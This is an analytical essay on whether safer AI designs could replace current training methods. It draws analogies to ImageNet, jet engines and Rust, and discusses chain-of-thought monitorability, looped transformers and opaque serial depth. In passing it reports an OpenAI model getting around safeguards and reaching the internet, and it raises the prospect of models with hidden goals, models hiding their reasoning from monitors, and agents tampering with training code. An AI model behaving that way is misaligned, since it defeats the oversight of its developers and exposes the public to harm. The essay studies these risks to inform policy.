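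Critics also fear that a law would lock in a bad choice of design. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that favours independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules "and freezing them in place won't work". The mid-deck tanker illustrates his point. Lawmakers could follow the International Maritime Organization and accept any design that a developer shows to be equally safe, but there is no agreed way to measure equivalent safety for AI. The developers of ordinary agents would be the first to apply, with more money and more test results than anyone else. Accepting those results would let ordinary agents avoid the requirement, while few developers could use the exception if officials demanded a proof.

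The existing method might also be fixable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, can guarantee that the companies' repairs will fail. The argument for banning the method is that there is no strong assurance the repairs will work either. That supports putting the burden of proof on developers, as California proposes, more than it supports banning one training method, because a developer might one day meet the burden with a repaired version of that method.

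Bengio's claim that demonstrating a safe method would make regulation easier persuasively answers the first of these objections. Lawmakers could require a method that existed, inspectors could practise on it, and companies could estimate the cost of switching. A demonstration might also reduce companies' fear of losing to rivals if it were large enough to show that the safer design was competitive. A small model would not show the cost of switching or whether the design was competitive. Success would also increase the danger of locking in the wrong design, since the first alternative to work would be the obvious one to write into law.

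## Stalled methods, from image recognition in 2012 to AI in 2026

Even without a new law, developers might look for another design if their current methods stopped improving. In 2012 a neural network beat the established method of image recognition by such a wide margin that nearly every competing team had switched within two years. The dominant AI design was still improving quickly at the end of 2026, and nothing similar was happening to it. If it did stall, developers would have most reason to adopt the most capable replacement, whether or not it was safer, and some of the candidates reason in a form that people cannot read.

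### How one entry changed image recognition

Before 2012, most image-recognition programs relied on hand-designed features. Engineers wrote rules that turned a picture into a list of measurements, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch. A fairly simple program then learned which measurements went with a dog and which with a lorry, but it could learn only from what the engineers had thought to measure.

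From 2010, researchers could compare these programs in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored all the programs on the same held-out images. A program could offer five labels for each image and made an error if none was right. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or about 9% fewer errors.

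*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that AlexNet, the only neural network in the 2012 contest, had an error rate of 16.4%. That was 36% lower than the previous winner's rate. The runner-up's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than AlexNet's, so the best program with hand-designed features had made no progress since the year before. One year without progress is weak evidence of a stall, though. The organisers had also changed some of the categories, although their paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes the years as comparable because the amount of data stayed the same.

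AlexNet learned its own features. Its first layer slid small grids of numbers across the image, and each grid responded strongly wherever the image matched its pattern. Training adjusted the grids until they picked out useful patterns, which later layers combined into larger ones. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes training it with "a very efficient GPU implementation". GPUs are the graphics chips that had by then won Hooker's hardware lottery.

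Rival teams could easily switch to neural networks because they could buy the same chips in a shop and AlexNet's designers released their code. All the teams took the same test, so the winners could not have chosen easier pictures, and their margin was too large for anyone to expect to close it by adjusting the old method. By 2014 nearly all the entries were neural networks and the winning error rate was 6.7%. In 2015 it fell to 3.57%, below a trained person's rate of about 5%. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017.

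The replacement was also ready because a few researchers had kept working on it while it was unpopular. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for this work, recalled that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" such networks until the 2012 contest. This history supports funding safer designs before there is demand for them.

But those designs have no equivalent of ImageNet, which measured something every team wanted. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how the contest shaped the field, as researchers adopted new training techniques because they improved ImageNet scores. There is no agreed way to score the absence of hidden goals. A contest like ImageNet would give a Scientist AI predictor and an ordinary agent the same score if they answered the same number of questions correctly, even if the agent had hidden goals.

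Language models went through a similar change after 2017. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carried a summary forward, so training on 1,000 tokens took 1,000 consecutive steps. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, lets graphics chips process all the tokens in a training text at once. Recurrent networks still worked, but transformers used the hardware better and developers could make them much larger.

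### Leaving an engine that still works

Engineers sometimes look for a replacement before a method stalls. In a 1980 history of the turbojet, Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where a technology still works, but science suggests that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different technology will do much better.

In the 1920s and 1930s aircraft with piston engines and propellers were getting faster every year. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-shaped aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, and that a propeller could not take it there. The tip of a propeller blade moves at

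√(v² + (πnD)²)

where v is the aircraft's speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. For a three-metre propeller turning 1,400 times a minute, the tip moves at 242 metres per second when the aircraft flies at 100, and at 333 when the aircraft flies at 250. Sound travels at about 300 metres per second at an altitude of 10 kilometres, and a blade that approaches that speed wastes much of its power on shock waves. A slower propeller only postpones the problem, because the aircraft's own speed counts too.

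Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, and Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, each designed a jet engine in the 1930s. Neither came from the piston-engine industry, whose engines were still improving. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and propeller-driven fighters kept getting faster for several more years.

Bengio's argument about AI has the same form. He predicts that training by reward will become more dangerous as models become more capable, however well they behave today. But the theory behind his prediction is much weaker than aerodynamics. Engineers could use aerodynamics to predict the speed at which trouble would start and test that prediction in a wind tunnel, whereas Bengio cannot say how capable a model must be before training by reward fails. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learn to new situations,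 and probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

The failure also harms different people in each case. An air force that kept propellers would have had slower aircraft than its enemies, whereas a company that keeps a dangerous training method may have the better product until the accident, and outsiders may suffer most of the damage.

That could change if companies refused to build models they could not monitor. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought, and he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. A predicted safety failure would then also limit capability, which is the nearest thing in AI to a presumptive anomaly. Companies would have a commercial reason to want a design they could trust.

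So far the companies have responded by slowing down. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve its successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet. Pachocki proposes better monitors and changes to how OpenAI trains its existing kind of model, but not a different design.

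### No plateau in 2026

Without a definition, people could call any disappointing release a plateau. A reasonable definition is a 12-month period in which developers keep increasing the computing power they use for training, new models reduce errors by less than a tenth on several tests where the best score starts below 80%, and companies are not holding back on purpose. The 80% limit excludes tests where scores are already near 100% and cannot rise much further, even if the models improve. Hand-designed image features would barely have met the condition on errors in 2011.

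Current methods have not stalled by this or any sensible definition. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles, and that its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that the proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

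GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On another OpenAI test, drawn from projects in consulting, finance and design, it scored 6.2 points higher while writing 22% fewer tokens. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released the same day, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost.

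The evidence is weaker outside mathematics and puzzles. Raschka notes that GPT-6 Astra was among the leaders on an independent index of coding tasks, but not far ahead of the rest. Pachocki writes that current methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, so a plateau in, for example, management or scientific judgment could go unnoticed for some time.

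Yann LeCun has long been the best-known critic who expects language models to reach a limit. One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors that build up. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each token and cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n

Models trained to reason can recover from their errors. If they couldn't, one error in 1,000 tokens would mean that a 1,000-token answer was right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. In an example from Raschka, a model looking for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 tries 5 and 5, gets the wrong product, and then tries 3 and 7. Agents also finish a day's worth of programming, which they could not do if every early mistake ruined the result. LeCun may still be right that learning from text is an inefficient way to understand the physical world, because the mathematics scores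 do not measure that understanding.

If scores flattened in 2027, people would first have to find out whether companies had chosen to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in September, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. If companies had slowed down on purpose, the flat scores would not show that their method was exhausted, and they would not need to replace it.

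### Who would gain from a stall

Companies that are behind would gain first, because they could catch up with a leader that had stopped improving. Their customers would start to choose on price, and a company that couldn't compete on price might then gamble on a new design.

Whether a safer design would benefit from a stall depends on the cause. If developers ran out of useful data or affordable computing power, Scientist AI would face the same shortage, because it uses the same kind of network and much of the same text. It would have a better chance if the problem lay in reinforcement learning, for example if models became so good at satisfying their graders that further training no longer improved their work. Guaranteed safe AI would lose from almost any stall, since its supporters now count on ordinary models to write the proofs. However, ARIA might not have cancelled its machine-learning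 competition if those models had been improving more slowly.

A stall could also reduce the money available for every design. The largest technology companies are spending more than their operations generate because they expect AI to keep improving. If investors no longer expected this, they might cut funding for research on alternatives along with everything else, much as American utilities stopped ordering reactors of any kind.

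If the money lasts, a stall freezes V_I, the incumbent's value to the developer in the switching rule, but doesn't change the penalties. An alternative then has to be better by more than the switching cost, and its safety counts only if it affects the developer's revenue or penalties. In the earlier example, with the incumbent stuck at 100 and a switching cost of 15, a safe alternative that started at 80 and gained 10 a year became worth adopting after three and a half years. If a second alternative with no safety advantage started at 70 but gained 20 a year, developers would adopt it after two and a quarter years, and the safe design would never catch up.

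Penalties would change the order. If developers expected to pay 20 more for either of the less safe designs, the safe one would be worth adopting after a year and a half, before its rival was ready. The rival would keep improving faster, so it would still displace the safe design three years later unless the penalty grew. A stall therefore makes liability and regulation more important, because they would influence developers' choice at the one time developers were willing to switch.

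The more dependable benefit is time, because each year in which ordinary agents do not improve gives agents based on Scientist AI another year to catch up. A deliberate slowdown has the same effect, but those announced so far are short. Anthropic's six-week slowdown would cover about 4% of a three-year project.

### Challengers built for capability

LeCun's proposal is the best-known challenger, and he also makes a safety claim for it. He set it out in 2022 while at Meta and left at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, to develop it. The system would learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, mostly from video and other sensor data. It would predict an abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the movement of leaves. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million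 hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in those recordings.

To act, the system would search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

The task cost measures how far the predicted result is from what the user asked for. Engineers would write the guardrail costs, and neither users nor further training could change them. LeCun calls this objective-driven AI and argues that it would be safer than a language model, which learns its restrictions from examples and can be prompted to ignore them. An objective-driven system would check its guardrails each time it planned an action.

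The claim is somewhat persuasive, because people could read the objectives. But LeCun's system is an agent that searches for effective ways to reach a goal, which is what worries Bengio most. A delivery robot would push through a crowd if doing so reduced its task cost by 10 units and added a guardrail cost of only 8. Engineers could make the guardrail an absolute limit, but then they would have to define harm exactly, as in guaranteed safe AI. In either case, the robot would avoid only the collisions that its world model predicted, and a powerful search would tend to find plans whose harm the model had missed.

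Other challengers make no special claim about safety. Pathway, a small AI company, has built a model called BDH-CQ with only 150 million adjustable numbers. It reads a few examples of a puzzle, updates an internal memory of fixed size and works towards an answer without writing down any steps. *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* (Piacente, 2026) reports that it solved 29.5% of the 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier relative of ARC-AGI-3, with two attempts at each. Each puzzle cost $0.0007, about an eleventh of what GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cost on the same test, though Pathway's researchers warn that they calculated the two costs differently, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI może myśleć bez słów*. BDH-CQ handled rotated and shifted shapes well but had trouble with changes of colour and some combinations of rules.

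A score of 29.5% on an old test does not make this design a threat to the leading models. But if those models stopped improving, the low cost of designs like this would attract developers, and a large version might produce no written reasoning for them to inspect.

### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Developers can read their models' reasoning today because of a side effect of the transformer's design. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, and then has to output something. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes an intermediate result as text and reads it back in. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains, companies introduced this written reasoning to make models more capable, and it happened to be very good for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by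 a group that included Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls the chance to monitor it a "fragile opportunity". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else being equal.

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model that stores 22 layers and runs them twice, for 44 layers of processing. In a September comparison of designs, looping reached the same quality with about 7% to 18% less training computation. Looping also lets a model do more thinking before it has to write anything.

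Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny that OpenAI was using loops. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, though Raschka thinks it is probably right.

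Researchers can put a number on the concern. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a Google DeepMind team proposed counting the longest chain of calculations that a model can perform without passing through something people can interpret. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

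depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ h + log₂ s + 17)

L is the number of layers, h is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and s is the number of tokens the model can take in. The logarithms, both rounded up, appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, which takes 13 rounds for 8,192 numbers. With 100 layers, h = 8,192 and s = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running every layer twice doubles the depth to 17,200, slightly more than the depth of any public model that reasons in text. A model that took 1,000 steps of reasoning without producing text would have a depth of 8.6 million.

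Pachocki's factor of two is therefore a small step compared with what critics fear. It matters more compared with past growth. Redwood Research found that the depth of public models has barely grown in recent years and that doubling it would equal years of ordinary growth. Astral Codex Ten fairly points out that a looped layer hides no more than an extra ordinary layer would, and nobody objected when companies added ordinary layers.

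OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI's tests found the same trend in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi. People disagree about why. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 warning and now works at OpenAI, blames more intelligent models and not "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise, and that they have become better at controlling what they write. Raschka points out that more capable models have always needed fewer written steps. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence would fit a deeper architecture. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by training two models that differ only in their loops.

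Public models provide firmer evidence, because anyone can inspect their architecture. Kimi-K3, a recent Chinese model, has considerably more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Redwood Research finds somewhat concerning. But new architectures do not have to make matters worse. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts and revises many words together instead of writing them one by one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) suggests that the model still keeps most of the benefits of written reasoning, but warns that a lot of outcome-based training could change that.

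The dominant design can therefore change its architecture while keeping its two-stage training, and developers make such changes to get more performance for their money. If The Information's report is right, OpenAI made such a change despite knowing the risk to its main method of monitoring. Even if the report is wrong, OpenAI released two models in a row that were harder to monitor than the ones before. It has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not say what that limit is.

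A legal cap on depth would be much easier to write and check than a ban on training by real-world outcomes, because developers can calculate depth from the architecture before training begins. A cap would keep developers from moving to designs that do nearly all their reasoning without text, however capable those designs became. It would not help if OpenAI's explanation is correct, because then reasoning is becoming harder to read even at the same depth.

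## Memory-safe programming languages as a safer design that became competitive

Programmers are choosing Rust, a language that prevents most of the mistakes behind serious security holes, over C and C++ for some new code, although no law requires it. In Google's Android operating system, the kind of flaw that Rust prevents fell from 76% of all vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Google's programmers also had to redo less of their work in Rust, which gave them a reason to use it besides safety. But much old C and C++ code is still in use, and translating it on a large scale began to look affordable only in 2026, because of AI.

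### Writing where a program should not

C and C++ give programmers close control over a computer's memory, which makes programs fast. But neither language reliably stops a program from reading or writing memory it should not access. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical products such as Chrome and Windows to such errors.

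One of Wallach's examples is a short C program that checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes for the user's input and stores a number called "success", which starts at 0 and becomes 1 if the password is right. The program copies the input into the eight bytes without checking its length. If the user types more than eight characters, the extra ones overwrite "success", which is then no longer 0, and the program lets the user in. Even the correct password, "s3cr8tpw", is one byte too long, because C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text.

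Companies spent decades trying to catch such mistakes. Wallach lists twelve remedies, including training, coding guidelines and sandboxes that limit what a hijacked program can do. Google (2024) reported that its free service for testing programs with unexpected inputs had helped find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. Yet according to Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), memory flaws had made up almost the same share of vulnerabilities for over a decade. The remedies did not solve the problem, although there might have been many more flaws without them.

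### How Rust rejects the mistake

Safer languages had existed for a long time. Python and C# use a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a running program no longer needs. The collector sometimes interrupts the program to do this, and Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that a phone's modem cannot tolerate the delays. Programmers therefore stayed with C and C++ for this kind of work.

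Rust, which a Mozilla researcher invented in 2006, does most of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, enforces a few rules of ownership. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Several other parts of the program can borrow the value to read it, or one can borrow it to change it, but not both at once. No part can keep a borrowed reference after the value is gone.

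The compiler rejects these four lines:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

The first line makes a list of three numbers, and the second borrows a reference to the first number. The third line adds a fourth number. If the list has no room to grow, the program moves it and frees the old memory, so the reference would point to memory that might hold something else. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, which may seem to work for years. Rust's compiler reports an error because the third line changes the list while the fourth still uses the reference. Swapping the last two lines fixes the error.

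These checks take no time when the program runs, because the compiler has already done them. Other checks have to happen while the program is running. For example, the compiler often cannot know in advance which position in a list the program will access, so Rust checks then and stops the program if the position does not exist. Even so, Wallach describes Rust's speed and memory use as competitive with C's.

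### The Android figures

Google (2024) reported that memory flaws had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, as its programmers moved to memory-safe languages. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common. Rust was not the only cause, since Android also uses Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Google's own programmers wrote very little Rust for it before 2023.

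Google achieved this mainly by changing how it wrote new code, even though much old code remained. An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a product contains 200 undiscovered memory flaws, and each year testers find and fix a fifth of those remaining. If new C++ code adds 40 flaws a year, the total stays at 200. If programmers write all new code in a safe language and add none, about 52 are left after six years, though nobody has rewritten the old code.

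Vander Stoep also compared Rust with C++ in changes of similar size by Android's own programmers, many of whom use both languages.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before a change is accepted | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes later withdrawn | About a quarter as many |
| Memory flaws per million lines | About 0.2, against about 1,000 |

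The last row is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, which Google caught before release. Even with five flaws, the rate would be a thousandth of the one for C and C++. A more serious doubt is that the Rust code is newer, so testers have had less time to find its flaws. The other rows could partly reflect which tasks programmers choose to do in Rust. But withdrawing a change disrupts several teams, so even a much smaller advantage would be valuable to Google.

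Vander Stoep thinks reviews of Rust code sped up between 2023 and 2024 because the Android team had gained experience with the language. This is the learning by doing in Arthur's model of lock-in, and here it helped the newer technology. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's Android programmers added slightly more lines of Rust than of C++, after subtracting the lines they deleted. They still write new C++, but Rust has begun to displace it in new work on this one large product.

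### New code first, official support later

Rust could enter Android gradually because Rust and C++ code can work together in one program. The modem in Google's Pixel 10 phone is an example. Modem software runs to tens of megabytes, much of it secret, and Jacobs reports that rewriting it is unrealistic for now. Google's security researchers had catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the Exynos modems that Pixel phones use, 18 of them severe. Google therefore used Rust to replace one exposed part, which reads the messages that phones use to look up internet addresses. The new part adds about 371 kilobytes and handles those messages before any of the old code can.

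The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that Android and most servers use, has also adopted Rust. LWN's *The (successful) end of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025) reported that the kernel's senior developers agreed in December 2025 that Rust was no longer an experiment there. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the work, warned that Rust still doesn't work with every kernel configuration or type of processor, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025). The kernel also relies on features of Rust that its developers have not yet made permanent, as the Rust Project's *Rust for Linux* explains. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's maintainers, expects new drivers to use Rust more and more but does not expect anyone to rewrite the whole kernel, according to Root.cz's *Rust zachrání Linux před umělou inteligencí, říká Greg Kroah-Hartman*.

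The American government encouraged the change without requiring it. A White House report in February 2024 urged software makers to adopt memory-safe languages. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, asked them to publish a plan for memory safety by 1 January 2026. Curtail, a software company, calls this "guidance, not statute", but expects government purchasing rules to make it compulsory in practice. Most of the fall in Android's memory flaws came before that deadline, so official pressure probably explains little of it. Such pressure may matter more to companies that sell to the government and have less money than Google to experiment.

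### The old code, and whether AI can translate it

In June 2024, international agencies reported that 52% of 172 critical open-source projects contained memory-unsafe code (Hurley, 2024). Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

At DARPA, the American military's research agency, Wallach runs TRACTOR, a programme that aims to translate C into Rust automatically. Older translation tools copy C so literally that most of the result bypasses Rust's checks. DARPA's *TRACTOR* sets the higher goal of producing code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Six teams started in June 2025. By early 2026 they had worked only on small test programs, and Wallach thought it was too early to name a leader.

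In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of the model, working in parallel, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The new version is 2% to 5% faster than the original. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had a reason to publicise a success. Bun was originally written in Zig rather than C, but programmers manage memory by hand in both languages.

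Bun was unusually well suited to a rewrite with AI. Its tests make more than a million checks, and they worked on both versions because they are written in a different language from Bun's own code. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well. Much old C code has neither good tests nor anyone who remembers how it works, and Wallach thinks it is harder to prove that a translation behaves like the original than to produce the translation.

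In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate six C programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into safe Rust, for $460 to $1,780 each. The agents first cut each program down to a minimal version, translated that, and restored its features a few at a time, testing at every step. Every translation passed all the tests the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of the tests they had never seen. Most also ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the original.

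Developers can find the remaining differences by giving the old and new versions the same unexpected inputs and comparing what they do. Google used this method when AI helped it translate giflib, a small library for reading images. The library kept its speed, but the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi* reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has begun a three-year project with the University of Bristol that will treat all AI translations as unreliable until checks show that they behave like the original.

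By late 2026 AI had greatly reduced the cost of producing a translation, but people still had to decide whether to trust it. IFP, an American think tank, argues that human review has become the bottleneck and that the market won't pay for enough of it, because many critical libraries have almost no money for security. *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor* (Jonkers, 2026) reports that Google donates €40,000 a year to the foundation, which rewrites such libraries in Rust.

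### Objections to switching

Critics of rewriting point out that old code contains years of fixes and that a new version brings new mistakes. Sumner's translation introduced 19 known bugs, mostly from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves it out of the released version, so one feature worked in testing and broke in release. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19, and the new version also corrects 128 bugs in the old one. The rewrite was worthwhile for Bun, but rewriting would be less worthwhile for a stable program that nobody needs to change.

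Rust's guarantee also has gaps. Programmers can mark a section "unsafe" and do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling old C code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such sections, and so was the flaw that Google caught before release. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, November 2026) described memory flaws in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Some could affect programs with no unsafe sections of their own. But reviewers can search for the word "unsafe" and concentrate on those sections, whereas in C a memory flaw could be almost anywhere.

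A third objection is that C and C++ are becoming safer themselves. Checked C, a safer version of C, prevents many memory flaws with little loss of speed, but Microsoft found that the work of annotating old code held back adoption. The 2026 version of C++ includes an optional library that checks for some out-of-range accesses. Apple's latest chips label blocks of memory with one of 16 tags and stop a program that uses the wrong tag. If the tags are random, a stray reference would still match one time in 16. These are cases of absorption, and they make sense for code that nobody will rewrite soon. Google uses both Rust and such protections, and a protective feature in Android's memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting the flaw in its Rust code.

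### What a safer AI design could copy

Switching took little effort because programmers could use Rust for one new component and keep everything else. Scientist AI's plan to keep most existing techniques and data has a similar appeal, but a developer would still have to train a whole new model before getting any benefit. A large network can't be divided into separate components, so a developer can't train a small part of it by a safer method and leave the rest alone.

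A safer design could instead enter through new uses. Google put Rust where the old code was most exposed. Similarly, a bank might first use a Scientist AI predictor to assess risky transactions, a job it did not yet trust an agent to do. The predictor would not have to match agents at every task, but the agents elsewhere in the bank would remain as dangerous as before.

Rust also saved time for the companies that paid to adopt it. Safer AI might do the same if customers spent less time checking its answers or undoing its actions. LawZero could measure this in its planned comparisons of small models by recording how often people have to correct each system's work, as well as how often it deceives them. A result like Google's figure for withdrawn changes would give companies a reason to switch even if they never paid for the harm their systems caused.

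### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference from AI is that a compiler can check for memory safety. Computer scientists can define exactly which uses of memory are forbidden, and a programmer who breaks a rule gets an error message that points to the line. Neither a compiler nor formal verification can check a neural network for hidden goals, because nobody has specified exactly what it means for a network to have no goals. Buyers of safer AI would have to rely on evidence about how the developer trained it, which is slower to produce and easier to dispute than a compiler's result.

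Software also stays in use much longer than AI models do. One of the mistakes in Linux that Kroah-Hartman cites had been in its Bluetooth code for 15 years. A safer AI design would not have to work beside old models for nearly that long. But frequent retraining also removes an advantage Google had with Android, whose old code became safer as testers fixed it. Each new AI model can bring dangers that testers have not seen before.

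AI agents might make it cheaper to replace the design they are built on. Agents were able to translate Bun because the compiler and tests kept revealing errors, starting with about 16,000 from the compiler. They could similarly adapt a company's training software to a new design. But passing the tests would show only that the software ran correctly. The developer would need another way to find out whether the new model had hidden goals, and would have to trust the old agents not to have tampered with the code that trained it.
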